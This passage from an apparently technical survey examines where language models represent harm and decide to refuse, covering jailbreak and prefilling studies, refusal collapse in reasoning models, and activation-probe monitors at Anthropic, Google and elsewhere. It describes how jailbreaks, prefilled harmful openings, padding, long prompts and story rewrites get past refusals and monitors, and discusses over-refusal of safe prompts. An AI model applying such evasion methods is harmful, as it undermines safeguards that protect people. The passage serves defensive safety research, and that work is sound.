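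Part of the increase from 39% to 55% arises because the normal model had one attempt at each request, while the combined figure counts a success at any of 13 layers. An unusual first token might also lead the model away from its stock refusal, in which case the success would not be evidence about the information in the intermediate state. The scores are uncertain too, since agreement among human raters of the responses was only 0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the automated rater lowered it to 0.378.

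### Jailbreaks and over-refusals

Jailbreaks and over-refusals occur in models that nobody has altered, so they offer a more natural test. Weng and colleagues summarise what happens inside the model with two numbers. The perception score $P$ measures how strongly attention updates indicate harm, and the decision score $D$ measures how much the MLPs promote refusal words:

$$P = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_P|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}_P}\frac{s_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_D|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}_D}\text{RWS}^M_\ell$$

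Here $s_\ell$ is the harmfulness probe's output at layer $\ell$ before conversion to a probability, and $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of that output on the training prompts. If two layers have outputs 2 and 1 standard deviations above their means, $P$ is 1.5. The decision score averages the refusal writing scores of the MLPs.

The researchers used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to select the layers for each model. For $P$, they chose neighbouring layers where the probe worked about as well as at its best layer. For $D$, they usually chose the first run of layers after $P$ where MLPs consistently wrote more refusal on harmful prompts.

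| Model | Layers | Layers for $P$ | Relative depth | Layers for $D$ | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 | 14–18 | 0.45–0.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 18–23 | 0.44–0.56 | 28–31 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 18–21 | 0.51–0.60 | 21–23 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 48 | 25–28 | 0.53–0.60 | 32–35 | 0.68–0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 38–39 | 0.97–1.00 | 39 | 1.00 |

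None of the layers used for $P$ is in the first third of the network, so a low score doesn't show that the early layers failed to encode the harm. They may have encoded it in a form that was lost before the middle layers.

Weng and colleagues plotted the average perception ($P$) and decision ($D$) scores of several kinds of prompts for three models. Ordinary requests that the models answered had low values of both, and AdvBench requests that they refused had high values of both. Scores for jailbreaks differed across the four automated methods used to generate them. Those from ReNeLLM had the lowest $P$ and fairly low $D$, and succeeded most often. This fits a failure of recognition, in which the model fails to refuse because it no longer represents the request as clearly harmful.

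Jailbreaks from PAIR and AutoDAN left more of the perception signal intact, but the decision scores were still low and the attacks often succeeded. These cases come closer to refuting the strongest claim, because the model retains information about harm and complies anyway. GCG prompts had decision scores near those of AdvBench and succeeded less often. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that some suffixes draw attention at the prompt's final tokens away from the harmful instruction.

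A low decision score $D$ in a successful jailbreak partly measures the outcome itself, because a model that is about to comply gives little support to refusal words. The perception scores $P$ are more informative. They were higher for PAIR and AutoDAN than for ReNeLLM, but not necessarily as high as for refused requests. A signal at half its usual strength might normally be too weak to cause a refusal. Group averages can't rule this out, so researchers would need to match individual jailbreaks with refused requests that have the same $P$ and see whether the responses still differ.

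Zhao, Huang and colleagues studied harmful requests that models wrongly answered. These are a clearer case, because the models still represented the requests as harmful at the end of the question. But that representation may have become detectable there well after the first third of the layers.

Over-refusals show the opposite pattern to ReNeLLM's jailbreaks. Weng and colleagues found that the safe XSTest prompts a model refused had higher average perception and decision scores than those it answered. This held in all three models, although the refused prompts' perception scores stayed below those of AdvBench requests. The same difference appeared in a second collection of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals. So when a model wrongly refuses to explain how to kill a process, it probably represents the question as more harmful than the safe questions it answers, and the mistake doesn't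 arise only in the layers that produce the refusal.

The safe prompts that models answer could be stronger evidence against the claim that early layers decide safety judgments, because a word like "kill" may trigger an early harm signal that later layers override. *Before the Last Token* found a similar pattern across token positions, but Weng and colleagues measured perception only from the middle of the network onwards, so they could have missed a signal that was overridden before then. Running the same probe on these prompts from the first layer onwards would show whether there was one.

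## When refusal is decided during generation

A model runs through all its layers once for every token it writes, so a refusal can be located by token as well as by layer. A 50-token reply to "How do I kill a person?" takes 50 passes, and any of them can change the course of the answer.

Suppose that layer 20 produces a strong refusal signal at the last position of the prompt, and the model then generates the word "I". That word enters layer 0 as a new position. At each layer, attention can read earlier positions only as they were when they entered that layer, so the new position can pick up the signal from layer 21 onwards. Layers 0 to 20 get no information about the signal except through the word "I". A late layer's result can reach the early layers only through the generated text, so an attacker who changes that text changes what the early layers receive.

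*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows this repetition with the logit lens, using 17 refusals of harmful requests that begin much like "I'm sorry, but I cannot". The word "sorry" never ranked first before block (layer) 22, but ranked first in all 17 refusals by block 23. A few tokens later, "cannot" or a similar word again rose in rank across the blocks, ranking first in none of the refusals at block 18, 10 at block 22 and 15 at the last block. As the paper notes, these ranks do not show where the model commits to refusing.

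### The first few words of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few of these passes. They took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers. They fed these answers to a chat model and its base model, and at each token $k$ measured how far the two models' predictions diverged:

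$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.99 and "Step" 0.01, while the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 2.2. The divergence is 0 if both models assign the same probabilities.

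For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence between the chat and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had evidently taught it how to continue a refusal, so safety training only needed to supply the opening.

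The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a harmful opening times the probability of continuing after one. If these are 0.001 and 0.9, the total is 0.0009 and the model looks safe. An attacker who can write the opening themselves, a technique called prefilling, raises the total to 0.9. Ordinary training does little to lower the probability of continuing. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that reinforcement learning could penalise.

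As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of refusals. In half, the refusal came at once, and in the rest it came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
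| Prefill with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, which adds an optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Further training also does the most damage at the first tokens. Fine-tuning the original model on 100 harmful question-answer pairs raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and its predictions changed most at the start of the answer. In a separate experiment, penalizing changes to token probabilities, mainly for the first five tokens, kept the rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

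These are old models, but *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests after a 100-token harmful prefill. The paper also tests the remedy on longer prefills. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma 2 9B model with this kind of training refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the dataset, while the original model refused at most 1.3%. The training helps well beyond the 100 tokens it covered, but its effect fades. These figures may understate safe behaviour, because the test counted only refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens and would miss an answer that became harmless without one.

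Other training methods may extend the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that ordering training examples from easy to hard and updating the reference model in stages makes safety less dependent on the first few tokens.

A model can retain the ability to refuse even while it continues a harmful answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted template markers into the middle of such an answer, using the ones that normally open the assistant's turn. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The markers probably work because training has taught the model to refuse right after them.

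### Reasoning before the answer

Weng and colleagues also followed six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, through the reasoning that comes before the visible answer. They took measurements at the start of the assistant's turn, at the start of the reasoning, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through it, and at the answer boundary.

Probes could detect harmfulness at all six positions. Their AUC was roughly U-shaped, falling inside the reasoning and recovering at the answer boundary. The MLPs' refusal writing, summed over the layers, stayed weak at all three points inside the reasoning and then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the answer boundary. With reasoning switched off, the median there was still 13.94 for the MLPs, compared with −1.47 for attention, so the jump doesn't require any reasoning text.

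The choice of refusal words doesn't explain the jump either. Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with four word lists. In all eight combinations of model and word list, the value at the answer boundary exceeded the highest value inside the reasoning by 10.00 to 26.47.

This timeline shows when the model prepares to write a refusal, which may be long after the outcome has become predictable. The score tracks only opening words such as "Sorry" and "Sure", and neither is a likely next word halfway through a sentence of reasoning. The score should therefore be low there even if the model is certain to refuse.

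Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on a model's last-layer state at the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A classifier that saw only which token the model had written did much worse, so the state contained predictive information beyond the token's identity. When they moved the probe back through the prompt, it worked poorly over most of the text and improved sharply near the end.

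They then cut each reasoning trace at several points and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If a share $q$ of these answers are refusals, $4q(1-q)$ measures their disagreement, from 0 when all eight agree to 1 when they split evenly. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 with only the first 20% of the reasoning, whereas deciding each answer by coin flip would give an average of 0.875. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome.

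However, agreement among answers from the same cut doesn't show whether the outcome changes between cuts. If the model answers straight from the shortened trace, all eight answers could comply at 20% and all eight could refuse at 100%, and the disagreement would be 0 both times. Comparing the models with reasoning on and off avoids this problem. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Reasoning therefore usually didn't change whether the model refused, but it did for about 30% of prompts in the least stable group.

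The reasoning text can also suggest more deliberation than there is. In 15% to 34% of traces, the wording switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer.

### A drop at the first generated token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, report that some reasoning models lose much of their refusal signal as soon as they begin to write. They compared ordinary instruct models with three models from the same families that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces from its R1 model. For each layer of an instruct model, they derived a refusal direction by disabling the attention heads most responsible for the model's refusals. They then measured how far each model's states pointed along these directions and averaged the results over the layers to get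 a score, $S$.

Let $G_{-1}$ be the instruct model's $S$ minus the reasoning model's just before the first generated token, and $G_0$ the same gap at that token. The collapse is the growth of the gap relative to the average size of the four values of $S$:

$$R = \frac{G_0 - G_{-1}}{\tfrac{1}{4}\left(|S^{\text{inst}}_{-1}| + |S^{\text{reas}}_{-1}| + |S^{\text{inst}}_{0}| + |S^{\text{reas}}_{0}|\right)}$$

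If the instruct model stays at 1.0 while the reasoning model falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the gap grows by 0.6, the average size is 0.75, and $R$ is 80%. On 100 harmful prompts per pair, the mean $R$ was 189% for the 8B Llama pair, 20% for the 7B Qwen pair and 100% for the 14B Qwen pair.

The control with harmless prompts weakens the interpretation that these models stop detecting the danger. The 8B model's signal, which had the larger drop on harmful prompts, also dropped on harmless ones, while the 7B model's stayed fairly stable on harmless prompts. Part of the drop may reflect the start of reasoning. These models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", whether or not they later refuse, and the logit lens shows their deep layers favouring such words in both cases. The refusal directions come from instruct models that often open a refusal with "I'm sorry", so a state that is about to produce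 "Okay" would naturally score lower.

This would also reconcile the collapse with Ri and colleagues, who predicted the outcome from the first reasoning token. Information about a future refusal can remain in the state along a different direction from the one that produces "I'm sorry". But the two studies used different models, so nobody has yet shown both effects in the same model.

Yang, Yu and colleagues also intervened at the first generated token and measured how often the models answered requests from StrongReject, another set of harmful prompts.

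| What the researchers changed | Harmful answers, 7B Qwen model | Harmful answers, 8B Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| Made the reasoning begin with "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| Made it begin with "Let's think about safety first." | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Added the refusal direction at the first token | 15.0% | 7.4% |

Replacing "Okay" with "Safety" at the start of the reasoning prevented most of the harmful answers. But "Safety" also introduces a topic, and the experiment didn't include a neutral word for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of removing "Okay".

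A further test supports the importance of position. The researchers trained a single artificial token to make the models safer. At the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning, it reduced harmful answers to 4.8% and 2.2%. A token trained for the very beginning of the prompt gave rates of 64.9% and 41.9%, higher than with no token. The token at the end also made the models refuse more of the safe XSTest prompts, and the 7B model's refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 37.2%.

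### A drop at the end of the reasoning

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a last-layer probe to separate refused AdvBench requests from ordinary conversations, then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning. In models that often gave harmful answers, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off during the reasoning, and then fell sharply at the template markers that end it. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

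Every refused request in the training data was also harmful, so a high refusal score midway through the reasoning may show only that the model represents the request as harmful, not that it tends to refuse. Interventions provide stronger evidence. Yin and colleagues identified attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered the refusal score at the closing markers. Disabling the strongest 3% brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%, from about a third on one benchmark. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the drop in the score and made refusals more common.

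This drop occurs near where Weng and colleagues saw refusal writing jump. The two results are compatible because they describe different models and outcomes. At the end of the reasoning, one model turns its information about harm into refusal words, while another suppresses that information and answers.

A refusal can also depend on the reasoning the model has already written. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the 8B Llama reasoning model towards compliance after it had refused. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when the written reasoning was held fixed, 70% when it was removed, and 94% when the model rewrote it under steering. The rewritten text kept 48% of that last effect after they turned the steering off. By then the altered activations were gone, and the model was processing the compliant text from layer 0 upwards like any other input.

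### What a reading of the prompt can miss

Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, nothing in the answer can change the states at the prompt's positions. A probe that correctly flags "How do I kill a person?" at layer 8 will return the same score whether the answer begins with "I can't" or with a harmful opening that an attacker supplied. The same is true at layer 31, so probing a later layer doesn't help. In the prefilling experiments, adding five tokens turned refusals into harmful answers for about two fifths of the instructions, and no probe of the prompt alone could have distinguished the two outcomes.

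Prefilling is an attack on the output, so it doesn't fairly test what early layers settle in normal use, but the outcome can also change without it. Varying only the sampling settings produced harmful answers to more than half of the same instructions, and the poorly aligned reasoning models refused more often when they had less time to reason. In these cases the prompt alone did not settle the answer, even after all the layers had processed it, so the first third of the layers can't have settled it either.

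For most requests, a reading at the end of the prompt still predicts the outcome well. The probes of Ri and colleagues did so with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88%, and restoring skipped layers only while the model processed the prompt recovered most of FlexiDepth's lost safety. But the probes read the last layer, so they show that the outcome is often predictable early in the text, not whether early layers can predict it.

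Reading the model's internal state again during the answer can catch some of the remaining cases. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues examined harmful and harmless conversations, including many with disguised requests, at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Immediately after the prompt, the two groups overlapped on a two-dimensional map of their states. As the answer grew, the groups separated clearly when the researchers inserted the assistant's opening markers and read the state there, but not when they read it at the last word written. Across many models, linear probes at the inserted markers were more than 99.5% accurate. But these markers can attend to the answer as well as the request, so the probe may be detecting harmful instructions in the answer. That is enough to detect that an answer has gone wrong, but it doesn't show that the model had recognised the request as harmful before it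 began to write.

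## Detecting harmful requests from intermediate layers

A monitor built on internal activations can catch a harmful request if harmfulness is readable at any layer, so the safety judgment doesn't have to be made in the early layers. The monitor can work even when the model ignores that information and starts to answer. The usual alternative is a guard model, a separate language model that reads a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) estimates that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises computing costs by about 25%. A probe on the answering model's activations costs far less because the model computes those activations anyway.

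### Building the monitor

The developer first chooses which positions and layers to read. The activation at the prompt's last token can include information from all earlier tokens, but it may retain little about one dangerous sentence in a long document. Many monitors therefore score every token and combine the scores. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B (relative depth 0.39), got its best results from probes that give some tokens more weight than others.

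The developer then trains the readout on labelled examples, like any linear probe, and sets a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Because harmful requests are rare, the threshold has to be strict. If 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, it raises about 100,000 false alarms to catch 90 harmful requests. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is then correct. A high AUC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody could use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead compared their classifiers at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, with extra weight on the low end.

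When the monitor raises an alarm, the system can block the request, log it for review or escalate it to a more expensive classifier. Escalation allows a looser threshold, because a false alarm costs some computation but doesn't lead to a refusal. If the first stage costs $C_1$ per request, the second costs $C_2$, and a share $f$ of requests goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

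If a probe that uses almost no compute screens every request and sends 5% of them to a guard model that uses 20% as much compute as the main model, monitoring adds about 1% to the total. In tests on requests about biological weapons, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a first-stage probe could cut the compute used by a large classifier more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. The weakness of this design is that the second stage never examines harmful requests that the probe misses.

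### What reading early saves

When a probe reads the same model that will answer, placing it at an early layer saves computation only on blocked requests, because every other request still has to go through the remaining layers. A probe at layer 8 of a 32-layer model lets the system skip three quarters of the layers for each request it blocks. If it blocks one request in 2,000, this saves less than 0.05% of the computation used to process prompts. The probe itself needs very little computation at any depth. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs well under a million operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

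Reading intermediate layers saves computation when the monitor reads a separate model that doesn't have to answer. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes such a monitor, TACIT, for AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file editor or a payment service. TACIT passes the record of an agent's actions through an unmodified Qwen3-4B model and classifies that model's internal states, not the agent's.

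Jiao and Anderson measured accuracy by macro-F1. The F1 score for the harmful class combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of harmful cases caught:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If there are 120 harmful cases and a monitor raises 100 alarms, 80 of them correct, its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.73. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. The results below give it on a scale from 0 to 100.

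A linear probe on a single layer did best at layer 22 of 36 (relative depth 0.6), scoring 80.9 on validation data, compared with 79.0 at the last layer. The difference is small, but the developer can delete the 14 layers above layer 22 and save about 39% of the computation in each pass. A probe that combines several layers scored 86.2 at full depth and 85.3 using only layers up to 22.

The monitor is also faster because it generates no text. At full depth, TACIT took 40 milliseconds per record, while Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard model of the same size that generates its verdict as text, took 215.

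### One layer or many

Classifiers that combine layers are usually more accurate than those that use the best single layer. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate linear probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B, using states averaged over all tokens of a prompt or response. The probes' macro-F1 peaked at about 79 in the middle layers. The paper's full system, SIREN, which combines layers, reached 86.7.

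SIREN uses the single-layer probes to select its inputs. Their training penalises large weights, which pushes most weights towards zero, and SIREN keeps only the entries of each state with the largest remaining weights. In one Llama model, a fairly strict setting kept 571 of 32,706 entries. SIREN then multiplies the entries from layer $\ell$ by

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{f_\ell - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

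where $f_\ell$ is the F1 score of that layer's probe on validation data. Three layers with scores of 70, 75 and 79 would get weights of 0, 0.56 and 1. A small neural network classifies the combined list. Giving all layers equal weight lowered the score by only about 1.3 points in the two models tested.

SIREN's gain of about 8 points over the best single layer comes both from using more layers and from replacing a linear classifier with a neural network. Its lead over Qwen3Guard-4B, which scored 83.4, is also partly due to its training data. Jiao, Liu and colleagues trained SIREN on the training portions of the seven benchmarks they tested it on, but used the guard models as released. However, SIREN also beat the guard models on a collection of reasoning traces that it had not trained on.

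*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* uses the layers differently. Its monitor, HERALD, computes a harm score at every layer and classifies the shape of the resulting curve. The direction for layer $\ell$ comes from linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference of means for how much prompts vary within each group:

$$v_\ell \propto S_\ell^{-1}\left(\mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

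Here $\mu_\ell$ is a group's average state and $S_\ell$ measures the variation within groups. The harm score is the cosine similarity between this direction and the state at the last token. HERALD summarises the 32 or so scores in seven numbers, including the final score, the total rise, how often the score increases from one layer to the next, and the first layer where it passes a threshold. A network with 288 parameters uses these numbers to classify the request.

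The paper also offers a theoretical argument for the rising harm scores it measured. The argument assumes that harmful intent is encoded mainly in later layers, that the estimated directions are close to optimal, and that harmful prompts' scores rise with depth on average while harmless prompts' scores stay bounded. The last assumption is nearly the conclusion itself, so the argument adds little to the measured curves. It also isn't evidence that recognition comes late, because the first assumption already includes that claim.

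The paper's comparison of layers is more useful. It gives the average macro-F1 over eight benchmarks when HERALD can use only some of them.

| Layers used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Late third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
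| All layers, random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

Restricting the monitor to the early third of layers lowers its score by about 6 points compared with using every layer. The early layers also seem weaker than their scores make them look, because they beat the control in the last row by only about 3 points. That control uses the same classifier with random directions in place of the harm directions, and it still scores 77 to 80, presumably because even arbitrary projections pick up differences in topic and phrasing.

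Using the shape of the curve improves detection only slightly over using the final layer's score alone. In OLMo2-7B, the final layer's score alone gave 87.8, 1.5 points less than the full system. The gap was slightly larger on disguised harmful requests, where the final layer gave 96.3 and the full system 98.4. Jailbreaks crossed the threshold at around layer 7 on average, and prompts with social stereotypes at around layer 19. This could mean that models detect some kinds of harm earlier than others, but the early layers may only be detecting the unusual form of jailbreaks.

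The best layer also depends on the model and the task. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes on a Claude 3 model worked consistently well up to the final layer, so the decline that Jiao and Anderson saw near the top is not universal.

### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic and Google have both described monitors for their public models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic designed theirs to stop jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every token. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

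The researchers chose to read all layers after testing probes on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts against an earlier model. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe that read every layer, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifiers' scores, so the probe and a classifier were less likely to misclassify the same request.

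In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% extra computation, down from 23.7% for Anthropic's first system.

Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An older design had 13 in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times the rate. One weakness is too few to estimate the new rate precisely, but no tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

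*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google monitor that looks for requests to help with cyberattacks by reading one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's findings informed the probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. To set the monitor's threshold, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 10 times as heavily as a missed attack. They weighted a false alarm on a legitimate security question less heavily than a missed attack, because such questions can closely resemble malicious ones.

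Their hardest engineering problem was long prompts, which can run to a million tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and 899,900 tokens of ordinary code score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for code alone. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but among a million harmless tokens some will score high by chance. Kramár and colleagues compromised by taking a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and using the highest. The table compares this method with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a guard model.

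| Monitor | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, gradual conversations | Missed attacks, rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Chosen probe, runs of ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

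The chosen probe was trained only on short prompts, yet it handled long ones about as well as Flash. It was much worse than Flash at catching conversations that turn malicious over several turns and attacks rewritten as part of a story. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was uncertain gave a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

With the layer held fixed, the method of combining tokens made a very large difference here. For long inputs, a developer may therefore gain more from improving that method than from searching for the best layer. Kramár and colleagues did not test a probe on all layers, so it is not yet known how much Google's design would gain from using all of them, as Anthropic did.

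### Unfamiliar prompts, other languages and attackers

Probes often lose accuracy on data unlike their training examples, as Wang, Wei and colleagues found for harmful requests from new sources. Jiao and Anderson tested TACIT for this problem by holding out each of six collections of agent records in turn, training on the other five and scoring on the one left out. The multi-layer version's average score fell from 86.2 to 65.7, and on one collection it fell from 86.5 to 48.3, which is about chance. TACIT still scored slightly higher than the best guard model, which averaged 61.1 on the same data, but neither would be reliable on a new kind of task.

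There is less evidence for languages other than English. HERALD's training data is mainly English, and its paper advises developers to revalidate the monitor before using it in other languages. Balani and Panda's English-trained probes did little better than guessing on look-alikes in Amharic, so a monitor with a threshold set on English traffic could miss attacks or flag harmless questions in such a language.

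Attackers can also adapt to the monitor, even with crude padding. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered HERALD's score on one benchmark from 86.3 to 81.5. Using the highest harm score from any layer raised it to 83.8 but slightly worsened performance on unpadded prompts. A determined attacker would search for weaknesses in the specific probe, so Anthropic's tests with human attackers are stronger evidence than results on fixed collections of prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that their results came from attacks aimed at other systems.

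### Harmful requests and harmful answers

A monitor can detect harmful requests that the model itself fails to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built one, Latent Guard, after finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. It classifies a request by whether the model's internal state at the last token of the user's question is closer to the cluster for harmful requests or the one for harmless requests. In Qwen2, it detected 75% of the harmful requests that had got past the model using persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model with 8 billion parameters. They also report that the harmfulness signal barely changed when they retrained models to accept harmful requests.

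The 75% is only a detection rate, and a monitor that flagged every request would score 100%. The evidence that Latent Guard is selective comes from a different test, where it did well at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Its directions may not work across different kinds of harm, since Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do.

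Latent Guard works on these prompts because it doesn't predict what the model will do, so its score is weak evidence of which requests will lead to a harmful answer. This hardly matters for blocking requests, because the user loses little when the guard blocks something the model would have refused anyway. But a developer who counted flagged requests to estimate how much harmful text a model produces would get far too high a figure.

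The opposite case, in which a request looks harmless until the model has written part of the answer, is more dangerous. This can happen, for instance, when the user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads both together, the rate of serious weaknesses fell by about half. Their probe also keeps scoring tokens as the model writes.

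Training such a probe raises a problem, because each label applies to a whole conversation. Two conversations may share a harmless opening, with only one turning harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared part. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead weight the error at each token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

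where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate. With $\tau = 1$ and scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three points in a harmful conversation, the last point gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the most alarming stretch, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

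An agent's action may be harmful even when no message looks harmful. For example, an agent asked to check an invoice might pay it. Jiao and Anderson compared pairs of records that had identical messages and the same final action but different descriptions of the tool the agent called. In each pair, one description lacked information, which made the action unsafe. The verdicts of three guard models ranked the unsafe record higher no more often than chance. A direction in the guards' intermediate layers ranked it higher in up to 94% of pairs, and the signal weakened towards the last layer. When the researchers made the same change to the description of a tool the agent never used, the direction's ranking accuracy dropped to near chance.

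This direction was almost at right angles to the one for harmful content, and each ranked the other's pairs less accurately than its own. A probe that reliably detects "How do I kill a person?" may therefore miss an agent's unauthorised payment, even if the same layer contains the information needed to detect both.

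## Changing a model's safety behaviour at chosen layers

A monitor only needs a layer where harmfulness is readable, but a developer who wants a model to refuse more jailbreaks or fewer harmless questions has to change something that affects the answer. Researchers have tried freezing or training selected layers, rescaling weights, and altering how a finished model runs. Most chose where to intervene by measuring the model's internal activity, so their results also help show whether such measurements find good places to intervene.

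### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

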